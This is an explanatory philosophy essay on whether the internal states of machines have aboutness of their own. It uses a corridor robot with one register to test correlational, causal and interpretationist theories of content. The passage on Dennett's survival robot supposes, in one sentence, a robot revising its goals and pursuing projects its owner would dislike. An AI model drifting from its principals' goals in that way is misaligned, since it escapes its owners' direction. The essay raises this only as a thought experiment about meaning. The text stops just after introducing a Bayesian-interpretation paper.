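# Original and Derived Intentionality: Whether the Internal States of Artificial Systems Represent Anything by Themselves

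## What it is for an internal state to be about something

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief can be about icebergs and a film can be about Paris, but icebergs and Paris are not about anything. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, give these examples and define the term as "aboutness". The term comes from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming. Medieval philosophers coined it, and Franz Brentano revived it in 1874. Despite the spelling, intentionality has no special link to intentions. Jeff Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives the example of his own intention to finish an encyclopedia article by the deadline. That intention has intentionality because it is about a future action, but beliefs and judgements have intentionality in the same way.

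People who build or study machines also describe the machines' internal states as being about things. A programmer names a variable "door open". A researcher finds that one unit in a neural network (a program made of many simple units whose connection strengths are set by training) becomes active for pictures of dogs, and calls it a dog detector. Usually somebody has compared the internal state with the world and noticed that the two correlate. Whether the state is about doors or dogs independently of that person depends heavily on what one takes aboutness to be.

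Aboutness is an unusual relation. A cup can sit on a table only if the table exists, but a person can want a two-ton diamond when there is no such diamond, and children who believe in Santa Claus have a belief with a definite subject. Aboutness also depends on how the object is described. Suppose that Jones, unknown to his neighbour, is the Mad Strangler. Anyone sitting next to Jones is sitting next to the Mad Strangler, but a neighbour who believes that Jones is harmless does not thereby believe that the Mad Strangler is harmless. Finally, a cup moved from the table to a shelf is still the same cup, but, as Dennett and Haugeland point out, a belief about a frog cannot become a belief about a house and remain the same belief.

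### Vehicle, content and being wrong

A representation is a state that stands for something and can be correct or incorrect about it. The vehicle is the physical state that does the representing: ink, a pattern of activity in a brain, a charge in a memory chip. The content is what the vehicle represents as being the case. Ordinary talk does not distinguish the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* notes that "belief" can mean either the state a person is in or what the person believes. But vehicle and content vary independently. The letters g-i-f-t mean a present in English and poison in German, and sound, ink or electric charge can carry the news that a train is late.

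Two expressions can also apply to exactly the same things and still differ in content. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" apply to the same animals, but someone who says that Dolly the sheep has a heart has not said that she has a kidney. Speaks uses a similar case from W. V. O. Quine to make this point. So even if two conditions in the world always occurred together, that would not settle which of them a state was about.

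Being about something also involves the possibility of error. Fire causes smoke, so people can learn about a fire from its smoke, but smoke can't be false. If someone in a theater audience sees smoke from a stage machine and runs for the extinguisher, the mistake is in that person's inference. But if someone shouts "fire" in a building where nothing is burning, the shout itself is false, because the word still means fire. The philosopher Paul Grice, who drew this contrast, called the smoke's kind of meaning natural and the word's kind non-natural.

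Causation alone cannot explain how a state could misrepresent something. If a state were always about whatever caused it, it could never be wrong, and calling it right would mean nothing. A state can misrepresent only if its content stays the same when the world fails to match it. Much of the literature treats misrepresentation as the test of an account of content because the account must explain why a state keeps its content even when it is caused by something other than what it represents.

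### Original and derived intentionality

Brentano held that all mental phenomena have intentionality and that no physical phenomenon does. Words, maps and fuel gauges look like counterexamples, since they are about things but are clearly not minds. Speaks thinks the best reply on Brentano's behalf is that such things derive their intentionality from something else, and that the claim should be restricted to original intentionality, which is not derived.

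On the view that Dennett and Haugeland describe, a printed sentence about Napoleon's exile to Elba is about Napoleon because it has a role in a language whose users have beliefs about him that they wish to communicate. The sentence has derived intentionality, which is aboutness that a state has only because some other interpreter, designer or user gives it that meaning. Addison Ellis's *Intentionality* gives the example of natural markings on a slab of rock that happen to match the layout of a town. It would be a stretch to say that the markings represent the town, because the match is an enormous coincidence. But if someone makes a stencil of them for a friend who is about to visit, the stencil is a map, even though the pattern is the same.

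A thought about Napoleon seems to be about him without anyone having to interpret it. If it needed an interpreter, that interpreter's thoughts would need one too, and so on. Thoughts are therefore the standard candidate for original intentionality, which is aboutness that a state has without inheriting it from anyone who interprets or uses it.

The fuel gauge is harder to classify. Once it is in the car, the needle's position depends on the fuel level whether or not anyone is looking, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its account of the philosopher Fred Dretske, lists the gauge among devices that carry information about their surroundings. But if the float in the tank sticks, the needle can stay at full after the tank runs dry. The needle still matches the position of the float, so the device still works as a float gauge. It is wrong only as a fuel gauge, and the obvious reason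 for calling it a fuel gauge is that a manufacturer built it as one and drivers use it as one. So the needle's dependence on the fuel seems to belong to the device, while the standard by which the needle can be wrong seems to come from people. Much of the later argument is about whether a machine could ever supply such a standard without people.

The phrase "original intentionality" comes from Haugeland's *Semantic engines* (1981), an introduction to the idea that intelligent beings are, in effect, computers whose symbols consistently make sense under some interpretation. Haugeland used it to name something a critic might say all such machines lack, because their symbols, like smoke signals, mean only what people say they mean. Haugeland was not persuaded. He argued that readers credit the opinions in a book to its author partly because the book does not respond to its own text, and that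 it would be much harder to credit a robot's opinions to someone else if the robot acted on them, defended them and revised them in the face of counter-evidence. He left open exactly what such a robot would need.

John Searle distinguished original from derived intentionality in several works from 1980 on, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the distinction to him and Haugeland. *Speech acts and intentionality*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarises his view as holding that the derived intentionality of language rests on an intrinsic intentionality of the mind and brain, which is biologically more basic. Jafarov (2019), in a dissertation on Searle, lists a third category in his scheme, "as-if" intentionality, which covers figures of speech. Somebody may say that a lawn is thirsty, for example, although strictly speaking the lawn has no states that are about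 anything.

Ellis defines original intentionality as the kind that is intrinsic to a mind, and Dennett and Haugeland's article uses "original" and "intrinsic" more or less interchangeably. Van Moer (2006) complains that many philosophers confuse the two and that the literature contains no strict definition of "intrinsic intentionality". The complaint seems fair, and the distinction matters. In ordinary philosophical usage, an intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings, such as a stone's mass, and original intentionality need not be intrinsic in this sense. Haugeland supposed that it depends on an object's structure or dispositions "relative to the environment", which makes it a relational property, though not one that an interpreter assigns. A state could likewise owe its content to its history rather than to a reader.

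From here on, "original" means only that the aboutness does not come from an interpreter, designer or user, and "intrinsic" appears only where an author insists on it. The contrasting term, "observer-relative", describes what is true of a thing only in relation to someone who describes, uses or interprets it. Van Moer adds that the intentionality of the same thing may be partly intrinsic and partly observer-relative. The example of the stuck fuel gauge makes some kind of mixture plausible.

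### One register in a corridor

A very simple machine is enough to raise the whole problem. A robot stands in a corridor that ends in a door. It has a light sensor, a motor and one internal register, R, which is a circuit that holds either 0 or 1. Light on the sensor puts R at 1 and darkness puts it at 0, without exception. R = 1 makes the robot drive forward. An open door usually lets light into the corridor, but sometimes it is dark outside, and sometimes a lamp is on behind a closed door. An observer who logs 100 visits to the corridor gets these counts:

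| | Lit (R = 1) | Dark (R = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door open | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Door closed | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

On a lit visit, light strikes the robot's sensor, the sensor raises a voltage, the raised voltage is R = 1, and R = 1 switches on the motor. This describes R's functional properties, meaning its causes and effects without any mention of what it is about. The description covers everything that happens inside the robot, but it doesn't mention a door. R would also start the motor if the same robot were in a greenhouse.

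Haugeland describes a computer as a device that moves tokens according to rules, as a player moves pieces in chess. The rules apply to the tokens by their type and position, regardless of what the tokens may mean. So the fact that R = 1 causes driving does not show that R = 1 is about a door, or about anything. Nor would this follow if R also had a purpose, since a heart has the purpose of pumping blood but is not about blood.

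So what does R = 1 stand for? There are at least four candidates.

If it stands for light (and R = 0 for darkness), the register is correct on all 100 visits.

If R = 1 stands for an open door and R = 0 for a closed one, the register is wrong on 10 visits: the 5 when the corridor is lit and the door is closed, and the 5 when the corridor is dark and the door is open.

If R = 1 stands for a raised voltage in the circuit, it can never be wrong, because R = 1 just is the raised voltage. It is reasonable to doubt that this counts as representation.

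If it stands for nothing, then none of the 10 mismatches between the light and the door was a mistake.

The wiring and the table are the same in all four cases. We cannot decide what the register represents by picking the content that gives it the fewest errors, because what counts as an error depends on the content. The register has a perfect record if we read it as representing light. But a fuel gauge also has a perfect record if we read it as a float gauge, even when it shows fuel in an empty tank and leaves the driver stranded.

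Perhaps R means something because somebody decides what it means. If an engineer writes "door open" next to R on the circuit diagram, then for anyone who reads the diagram, R = 1 means that the door is open, much as the stencil became a map. This is derived intentionality, and it is easy to confer. Erasing the label would not change how the robot drives. It is harder to say whether R would still represent anything without the label.

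Interpreters are not always as free as that suggests. Haugeland imagines a machine that prints strings of digits and arithmetical signs that look like gibberish, because all but one of its fifteen symbols stand for something other than the usual thing. There are over a trillion ways to reassign the ordinary meanings among the fifteen symbols, and nearly all of them produce more gibberish. Haugeland gives one that produces true equations, such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 12 × 4 = 48. He says that nothing in the symbols themselves favours this reading, but that it is a rare discovery and lets people predict what the machine will print next. An interpreter of R has much less to go on. R has only two values and one effect, so "light" and "open door" both make tolerable sense of what the robot does. A larger system might allow fewer readings, but whether it would then have a meaning of its own, or only be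 easier to interpret, is a separate question.

Speaks presents theories of content as rival ways to complete the sentence "an internal representation has a certain content if and only if ...". Seven proposals for completing it bear on the robot. On a correlational account, R = 1 represents the condition in the world with which it reliably correlates. Dennett, who rejects the division between original and derived intentionality, makes content depend on whether treating the robot as having beliefs helps to explain and predict its behaviour. Searle holds that R = 1 has meaning only relative to conscious observers. Teleosemantics ties content to the function that selection or training gave R. Another proposal requires that R = 1 produce an expectation that the robot itself can find to be wrong. In Charles Sanders Peirce's theory of signs, R = 1 also needs an interpretant, an effect through which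 the robot or someone else takes it to stand for its object. Theorists of autopoiesis, the organisation of a system that continually produces its own components and boundary, tie meaning to what matters for such a system's continued existence.

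## Meaning as correlation between a state and the world

A tree normally adds one ring a year, so a stump with twelve rings comes from a tree that was twelve years old when it died. This is true whether or not anyone counts the rings. On the correlational account, an internal state of an animal or machine likewise means whatever condition in the world it reliably correlates with. If that is right, a state can be about something without anyone interpreting it, whether it is a state of a nerve cell or of a register in a robot.

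A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because only she played the right causal part in producing it. Older theories relied on resemblance, which can't distinguish the twins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses this case to explain the appeal of causal theories, which Dennis Stampe helped to start in 1977.

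Fred Dretske's 1981 version uses the mathematical theory of information. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, identifies a signal's content with the condition at its source on which the signal's properties lawfully depend. He calls such information "perfectly objective" and argues that it has the kind of aboutness that a theory of cognition needs. Because a detector's output can depend by law on hearts without depending by law on kidneys, the account can at least begin to separate two contents that apply to exactly the same animals.

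Such correlations can also be measured. Engineers can test whether a sensor tracks what it should, and researchers train probes that use correlations between a neural network's internal states and various properties to read those properties off the states.

### Knowledge without stored sentences

Engineers reached a similar account for their own reasons. *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) contrasts two views of what it is for a machine to know a fact. On the interpreted-symbolic-structure approach, a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence of a formal language that expresses the fact, or could derive such a sentence from others it stores. A robot that knows the door is open has something like OPEN(DOOR) in its memory. But the word DOOR, like the engineer's label on the circuit diagram, seems to get its meaning from people.

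The situated-automata approach defines what a machine knows by how its states correlate with the states of its environment over time. Logic is a tool for the person analysing the machine, and the machine itself need not contain any. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986) use this definition in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*. They start from single gates and delays, treat each component as an agent, and work out how information flows from one to the next.

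The survey page *Rosenschein and Kaelbling* (1994) quotes an example from Kaelbling. A programmer tells a compiler called RULER that it is raining whenever bit 1 is on, that the ground is wet whenever it is raining, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. The programmer then asks for an output bit that is on only if the ground is wet, and the compiler produces a simple circuit with that property. The finished circuit contains no sentence about rain, but it depends on the programmer's first premise. If a bird can set off the rain sensor, the compiler's reasoning is still valid, but the output bit may come on when the ground is dry.

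### What the register knows

Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, define the idea exactly. A global state consists of everything relevant at one moment, namely the state of the environment and the local state of each component. A component p knows a fact φ in global state s if φ is true in every possible global state in which p has the same local state as in s.

Knowledge in this sense obeys a standard system of logic called S5. To see why, imagine sorting all the possible global states into bins, one bin for each local state of p. In any given state, p knows φ (written Kφ) just in case φ is true throughout the bin that contains that state. Four axioms follow:

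- If Kφ, then φ. The actual state is in its own bin, so whatever is true throughout the bin is true in fact.
- If Kφ and K(φ → ψ), then Kψ. If φ and "φ implies ψ" are both true throughout the bin, so is ψ.
- If Kφ, then KKφ. All the states in a bin share that bin, so p knows φ in every one of them.
- If not Kφ, then K(not Kφ). A single exception to φ in the bin is an exception for every state in it.

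The rest of S5 consists of the truths of ordinary propositional logic, the usual rule for drawing conclusions from conditionals, and a rule that p knows whatever the system can prove. This would describe people badly, because they miss consequences of what they know and are often unaware of their own ignorance. Fagin and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers have objected to S5 on these grounds, but reply that the axioms are uncontroversial for their own notion of knowledge. This seems right, since p doesn't have to do any reasoning.

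For the corridor robot, the bin for R = 1 contains two kinds of state. The corridor is lit in both, but the door is open in one and closed in the other. R = 1 therefore carries the information that the corridor is lit, but not that the door is open, even on the 45 visits when it is.

But suppose the designer assumes a building without lamps and leaves "closed and lit" out of the set of possible states. Then "open and lit" is the only state possible when R = 1. By the same definition, the robot now knows that the door is open when it is in state R = 1, even though the robot itself hasn't changed.

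A defender can reply that the designer made a mistake, because the log contains five visits on which the corridor was lit and the door was closed. That reply is correct for this corridor. In a corridor that really had no lamps, the smaller set of possibilities might be the right one, and R would then carry information about the door without anyone having to decide that it did. But somebody could still walk into that corridor with a torch while the door was closed. If the possibilities also include a short circuit that sets R to 1 in the dark, then R = 1 doesn't carry the information that there is light either. R carries less information as we admit more possibilities, and the definition leaves whoever sets up the model to decide where to stop.

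Fagin and colleagues show that much subtler assumptions matter too. Let Alice and Bob be two robots, and let φ be the statement that the line between them is up. Alice sends "Hello" and Bob receives it. Bob now knows that φ is true. Alice does not, but she knows that either φ is true and Bob knows it, or φ is false and Bob does not know that it is false. Suppose φ were instead a statement about the weather, and the robots observed the weather separately, never forgot anything and then exchanged honest messages over reliable lines. Alice could then never be in this state of knowledge. If she were, Bob could tell her "I don't know φ", and she would conclude that φ was false, although neither of them had any evidence of this beforehand. Fagin and colleagues conclude that an analysis of what a system's parts know has to take the properties of the whole system into account.

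### Degrees of correlation

Dretske's condition is as strict as theirs. A signal carries the information that p only if the probability of p, given the signal, is 1. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, called this requirement a mistake, though not one fatal to Dretske's general plan. R = 1 makes it 90% likely that the door is open, so it seems odd to say that it carries no information about the door.

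Information theory offers a graded measure. Before looking at R, an observer of the corridor has one full bit of uncertainty about the door, since it is open on half the visits. After looking at R, the observer would guess wrong 10% of the time, which leaves

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

of uncertainty. So R and the door share about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. R leaves no uncertainty about the light, so R and the light share the full bit.

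If R represents the condition with which it shares the most information, then it represents light. That may be acceptable for such a simple robot, but the account generally favors nearer causes over more distant ones. Roche and Sober call this the distality problem in *Disjunction and Distality*. For example, dogs cause patterns on the retina, and these patterns cause beliefs. If a belief depends more tightly on the retinal pattern than on the dog, the account implies that the belief is about the pattern. A theory on which no belief is ever about the outside world is mistaken.

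The reason is easy to see in the corridor. Once we know whether there is light, the door tells us nothing further about R. The chance of R = 1 given an open door is therefore an average of its chance given light and its chance given darkness, weighted by how often an open door lets in light:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

A weighted average of two different numbers is lower than the higher number unless that number has all the weight. So if open doors sometimes fail to light the corridor, the door must score lower than the light. Roche and Sober prove the general result and show that replacing simple conditional probabilities with the statistician's correlation coefficient or a version of mutual information does not help. They also quote a case from Marc Artiga and Miguel Ángel Sebastián about a brain region that responds to faces. Its activity probably depends even more closely on earlier activity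 in the visual system than on faces, but no one wants to conclude that it represents another part of the brain.

### Too many correlations and no mistakes

R = 1 also correlates with a running motor, a draining battery and, if most of the light comes from outside, the time of day. Shared information is also symmetrical, so the light in the corridor shares as much with R as R does with the light, but nobody thinks that the light represents the register. Resemblance theories have the same defect, since Judy resembles her photograph as much as it resembles her. We can make the relation one-way by counting only the causes of R, which rules out the motor and the battery. But the sun, the lamp, the power supply and every step between the door and the register remain candidates for what R represents.

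The strict definition has a different weakness. Its first axiom says that Kφ implies φ, so a component can't know anything false. Suppose the sensor jams and R goes to 1 in the dark. We might want to say that R is wrongly indicating light. But because this state was always possible, the definition implies that R = 1 never counted as knowledge that there was light, even on visits when the sensor was working. The possibility of the fault removes the content instead of allowing it to be false. This is reasonable for knowledge, which is what Fagin and colleagues set out to define, but a representation must be able to keep its content and be wrong. Dretske's demand for a probability of 1 creates the same difficulty, since it implies that the register, like smoke, can't misrepresent anything.

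The natural repair is to accept a less than perfect correlation. R = 1 would mean "open door" because the door is usually open when R is 1, and the five visits with a lamp behind a closed door would be mistakes. In 1984 Jerry Fodor gave the best-known statement of what is wrong with this. Whatever causes the supposed mistakes also goes with the state, so we can add it to the content. The following figures assume that the lamp was on only during those five visits, and that R = 0 stands for the opposite of whatever R = 1 stands for:

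| Candidate content of R = 1 | True when R = 1 | Errors in 100 visits | Information shared with R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 50 of 50 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Open door | 45 of 50 | 10 | 0.53 bits |
| Open door or lamp on | 50 of 50 | 5 | 0.76 bits |

"Open door or lamp on" does better than "open door" in every column. Its five remaining errors are the visits when the door was open but it was dark outside, and a more careful disjunction, "daylight through the door or a lamp", removes those too. This is the disjunction problem. If an account assigns a state whatever content fits best, it will tend to count each mistake as part of the content, and then the state can't be wrong.

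Stampe appealed to normal conditions. If lamps count as abnormal, only open doors set R to 1 under normal conditions, so R = 1 means "open door". But it might equally mean "open door in a corridor without lamps". Fodor also asked why a state should have the same content under bad conditions as under good ones. We could just as well say that a brain state means "dog" in daylight and "dog or fox" at dusk.

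Dretske explained error by appealing to a period of learning. During this period, a teacher makes sure that a learner's internal state responds only to dogs, and the state comes to represent dogs. If a fox later triggers the state, that is an error. Fodor objected that no clear line separates learning from having learned. He also pointed out that a fox would have triggered the state during training if one had appeared, so the training fits "dog or fox" as well as it fits "dog". We can rule out "dog or fox" by saying that the teacher meant to teach "dog", but then the content comes from the teacher. In later work, Dretske put more weight on the function that a state acquires.

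Roche and Sober tested whether a better measure of correlation could solve both problems. They examined eight basic theories that use only probabilities and causes, along with 240 combinations of them. Some could handle disjunctions and some could handle distance, but none could handle both, even though a theory passed if it gave the right answer under even one assignment of probabilities.

A small change to the robot shows how the two problems are connected. Suppose it has a left and a right light sensor, and light from the corridor always strikes one or the other, each half the time. Given R = 1, each sensor has a 50% chance of being lit, while the door still has a 90% chance of being open. The open door is now more probable than either of the nearer causes, but "left or right sensor lit" has a chance of 100%, so the door is the most probable candidate only if we ignore that disjunction.

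Roche and Sober found one formula that passes both tests, by comparing the squares of certain probabilities. They call it "rather strange-looking", and it fails a slightly stronger version of the disjunction problem. Their proof gives supporters of the approach a good reason to add something besides probabilities, but it doesn't show that the whole approach is hopeless, and they don't conclude that it is.

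### Fodor's reply

Fodor's own addition, first published in 1987, concerns how causal laws depend on one another. A fox in poor light can make someone think of a dog, but only because dogs make people think of dogs. If dogs stopped having this effect, foxes would stop too, whereas dogs would go on having it if foxes did not. On this theory, an internal state means "dog" if three conditions hold:

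1. It is a law that dogs cause the state.
2. If anything else causes the state, it does so only because dogs do, and the dependence does not run the other way.
3. The dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of which connection came first.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs, in which a bell comes to cause salivation because food already did, but salivation does not mean food.

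"Open door" fails the second condition for being the content of R = 1. Lamps also set R to 1, and the condition requires that they do so only because open doors do. But if we hang a blackout curtain across the doorway, lamps still set R to 1 even though open doors no longer do.

"Light" looks like a better candidate for the content of R. Doors and lamps both affect R through light, so if light stopped affecting R, they would too. The curtain shows that the dependence runs only one way. But light affects R by raising a voltage in the sensor. If we paint over the sensor, light no longer sets R to 1, but a raised voltage still would. The law about light therefore depends on the law about the voltage, and not the reverse. By this test, R represents a voltage inside the robot rather than the light outside it, which is the distality problem again.

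Fodor discussed this difficulty himself. Real dogs affect us by many routes, including looks and barks, so perhaps no single intermediate step underlies all the others. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, there may then be no fundamental law, and so, on this theory, no meaning. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa also objected that a well-placed electrode could produce almost any brain state, regardless of what dogs do. A battery touched to the right wire would do the same in the robot.

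Fodor's account may also be circular. It says that foxes cause the state only because dogs do. The obvious explanation is that people mistake foxes for dogs, but that already assumes the state is about dogs. In fairness to Fodor, the corridor robot is a hard case for him, because nothing in it amounts to mistaking a lamp for a door. A machine that stopped responding to the lamp once it had checked the door would come closer to what he describes.

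Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory, from 1999, is simpler. A term in someone's thought refers to the natural kind, such as a species or a chemical, whose members trigger it in the highest proportion of encounters. If one kind triggers the term on four of six encounters, another on three of three and a third on one of four, the term refers to the second, even though the first has triggered it more often. The theory rules out "dog or fox at night" as a referent because it is not a natural kind, and presumably rules out a pattern on the retina for the same reason. But these exclusions depend mostly on the restriction to natural kinds, which does not come from the correlations. The restriction also doesn't help explain how a term could refer to doors, which are not a natural kind. Questions may be another problem, because a child who has heard "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" more often than she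 has met pigs might respond to the question more reliably than to the animal.

### Who owns the representations?

Fagin and colleagues call their notion of knowledge external, and they do not claim that a register means anything to itself. Designers use the notion to reason about a system, but a process cannot answer questions on the basis of what it "knows" in this sense. A designer can compare R with the light, while the robot has only R. Mark Bickhard develops this point into a regress argument against correlational theories.

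Clancey (1989), in *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling*, asks whether the representations in several machines belong to the robot, its designer or an observer. In a conventional planning program, the designer puts descriptions of the world in the robot's memory. In Rosenschein's method, the knowledge is in the designer's specification. Philip Agre gave his program descriptions tied to what it was doing at the moment, such as "the-ice-cube-that-the-ice-cube-I-just-kicked-will-collide-with". Harold Cohen's drawing program AARON follows simple two-dimensional rules, such as finding enough space, while viewers see figures standing in a garden. An observer could correlate AARON's activity with the depth of the scene, though those rules are not about depth.

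Clancey thinks that under Rosenschein's method, the designer still decides which distinctions the machine makes. The specification lists the conditions the designer thought worth distinguishing, and compiling it into a circuit makes the machine faster without changing where those distinctions came from. Clancey adds that the designer may later reinterpret the specification, so its meaning is never objectively fixed.

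This last claim does not count against the dependence itself, since R would follow the light whatever the designer called it, and even without a designer. Clancey has a stronger case about the choice among dependences. The correlational account must pick one of them as the content and specify which situations count as possible. In the corridor, the designer did this by deciding whether to allow for lamps.

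In *An Internal Model Principle For Robots*, Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues (2024) try to replace the designer's labels, which they regard as inherently arbitrary, with a condition that a robot can check from inside. They call a robot "surpriseless" if no two sequences of movements leave it in the same internal state but with different sensor readings. They prove that if the robot and its environment can get from any joint state to any other, a surpriseless robot's internal states match the environment step for step.

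For instance, a robot moves round a ring of four rooms, one of which is lit. If it counts its moves in a repeating cycle of four, each count always goes with the same light reading. If it counts in a cycle of three, a count that once went with light will eventually go with darkness. The robot can discover this without anyone telling it about rooms. But the cycle of four would match the seasons just as well if the sensor registered light only in summer. Weinstein and colleagues themselves say that structural similarity to the environment does not make an internal configuration a representation of it.

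## Meaning as what an interpreter ascribes

On the correlational account, somebody had to choose which of the corridor robot's many correlations counted as its content. Some philosophers and computer scientists see nothing wrong with that. They think a state means what a good interpreter would take it to mean, and a good interpreter is one whose ascriptions of beliefs, goals or contents explain and predict what the system does. Interpretationism is the view that having beliefs requires nothing more than being open to this kind of interpretation.

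### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, John McCarthy (1979), a founder of artificial intelligence, asks when engineers may talk about machines in this way. He calls an ascription legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour or repair it. An ascription can be legitimate without being very useful.

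McCarthy's example is a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too hot, and otherwise does nothing. He ascribes three beliefs to it, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on. He admits that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, but they have the modest advantage of applying equally to thermostats that measure temperature by quite different mechanisms.

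Ascribing beliefs to thermostats was more useful when the upstairs of McCarthy's house overheated, because it suggested two possible explanations. The upstairs thermostat might have wrongly believed that the upstairs was cold, or the furnace thermostat might have wrongly believed that the water was cold. The actual cause was a stuck valve, and neither thermostat was mistaken. Even someone who has the complete code of a large computer program may need such hypotheses, since a full simulation could be a billion times too slow and the program's current state may be hard to observe.

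McCarthy lets B(s, p) mean that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. He lists criteria for judging a whole set of such ascriptions instead of defining belief outright. The beliefs should include their own obvious consequences, change sensibly as observations come in, and be as consistent as possible. The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. We should also ascribe no more beliefs than we need, which means ascribing none to a stone.

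Two interpretations can meet these criteria equally well. McCarthy offers a second reading of the thermostat, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and says it is unclear which reading is better. He expects few such ties in practice. He compares interpretation to solving a cryptogram, where nobody proves that a solution is unique, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the cryptogram is very short. A register with two values is like a very short cryptogram, so ties are more likely there.

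### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett turned the same idea into a general theory of belief. In *True Believers* (1981), he distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring. The intentional stance has four steps:

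1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it can perceive.
3. Work out what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true.

Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it has beliefs, and that there is no further fact about whether it "really" has them.

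If we take the intentional stance toward the corridor robot, we might say that it wants to leave and that, when it sees light, it believes the door is open. If we predict that it will drive forward whenever the door is open and stay put otherwise, we are right on 90 of 100 visits. If we take the design stance and say only that light switches on the motor, we are right on all 100. The intentional stance is worth using when the simpler stances are impractical, as they are with people.

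Dennett holds that the stance works only where there is a pattern to detect, so belief is not simply up to the interpreter. He imagines Martians who can calculate the motion of every particle in a stockbroker's body as the broker orders shares. They would predict the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone. But if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market, they would have missed something real.

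*Real Patterns* (1991) argues that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item in it. Its example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Some groups of cells, called gliders, move across the grid, and talking about gliders lets a person predict in seconds what would otherwise take thousands of cell-by-cell calculations. These predictions sometimes fail, for instance when a glider hits something, but the gliders are still real. McCarthy had already used the Game of Life to argue that robots built inside it would need to ascribe beliefs to one another even if they knew all its rules, because their simulations would always run more slowly than the game itself.

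### The coin machine and the frozen owner

Dennett used two thought experiments against original intentionality in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987). The first concerns a drinks machine, built in the United States, that goes into a state, Q, when someone inserts a quarter. If a metal slug of the right size and weight puts it into Q, the machine has made a mistake.

Panama has a coin, the quarter-balboa, that such a machine cannot distinguish from an American quarter. In the United States, the machine is in error when a quarter-balboa puts it into Q. Suppose a Panamanian company buys the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, and installs it in Panama. State Q now means that a quarter-balboa has arrived, and an American quarter would put the machine into Q by mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed. There also need not be an exact moment between the purchase and the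 first sale when the meaning changed.

Few people mind saying this about a drinks machine, because the meaning of its states obviously depends on its users. But believers in original intentionality hold that the meaning of people's thoughts doesn't depend on users in this way.

In the second thought experiment, someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century has to stay frozen in a capsule until then. If the capsule were in a fixed place, its power might fail or somebody might build a road there, so the sleeper's engineers put it inside a robot that can look for energy and avoid danger. They can't foresee what the robot will meet over four hundred years, so they let it form its own plans, bargain with other robots and revise its goals. It might even come to pursue projects that its owner would dislike.

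The only reason to deny that the robot has original intentionality, however sophisticated it becomes, is that its builders made it to serve someone else's purpose. But Dennett, following Richard Dawkins, points out that natural selection built human bodies as vehicles that helped genes survive. If the robot's origin makes its meaning derived, then human meaning is derived too, from natural selection, which has no thoughts. If we instead accept that the robot has original intentionality, then an artefact can have it.

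### Searle's and Dretske's replies

John Searle rejected the premise that a thermostat has beliefs in the sense that people do. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he quotes McCarthy's claim and argues that a theory of mind with this consequence has failed, because it should explain how people differ from thermostats. He also denied that natural selection could pass on any meaning. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he argues that nature contains only causes, and that people assign functions to organs based on what they value. On his view, natural selection designs things only in the "as-if" sense in which a lawn is thirsty, so it has no purposes to pass on to us.

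This reply shows that "our meaning is borrowed" doesn't follow from "selection built us". But it doesn't explain what gives human states their meaning (Searle himself appeals to consciousness), and it settles the survival robot case only for those who already agree with him about machines.

The regress of interpreters is also a problem for Dennett, because ascribing a belief is itself a kind of thinking. He can answer that the pattern must be there for a possible interpreter to use, but that nobody has to use it. An endless series of actual interpreters is then unnecessary. But his definition still mentions predictions and rational agents, so he explains belief using concepts that are already about minds.

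Fred Dretske accepted more of Dennett's account and drew the opposite conclusion. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) and *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), he treats functions as facts about how selection or learning shaped a system, so a system can have a function whether or not anyone assigns it one. The drinks machine owes its function to the people who bought it, whereas a person who learned to recognise coins has states whose function comes from that learning.

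Dretske seems to have the stronger argument. If "derived" means coming from an interpreter, designer or user, meaning that comes from natural selection is not derived, because natural selection is none of these. Dennett's argument shows that human meaning has a history, but meaning with a history can still be original. However, if an unthinking process can give a state original content, as Dretske's reply allows, then being a machine doesn't settle whether a system's states have any. It is also unclear whether such a process can make the content any more definite than it was in the drinks machine.

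### Beliefs as probabilities

Dennett's test is predictive success, which comes in degrees and depends on what the predictor can calculate. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) ask the more exact question of whether a machine's changes of state can consistently be read as changes of belief.

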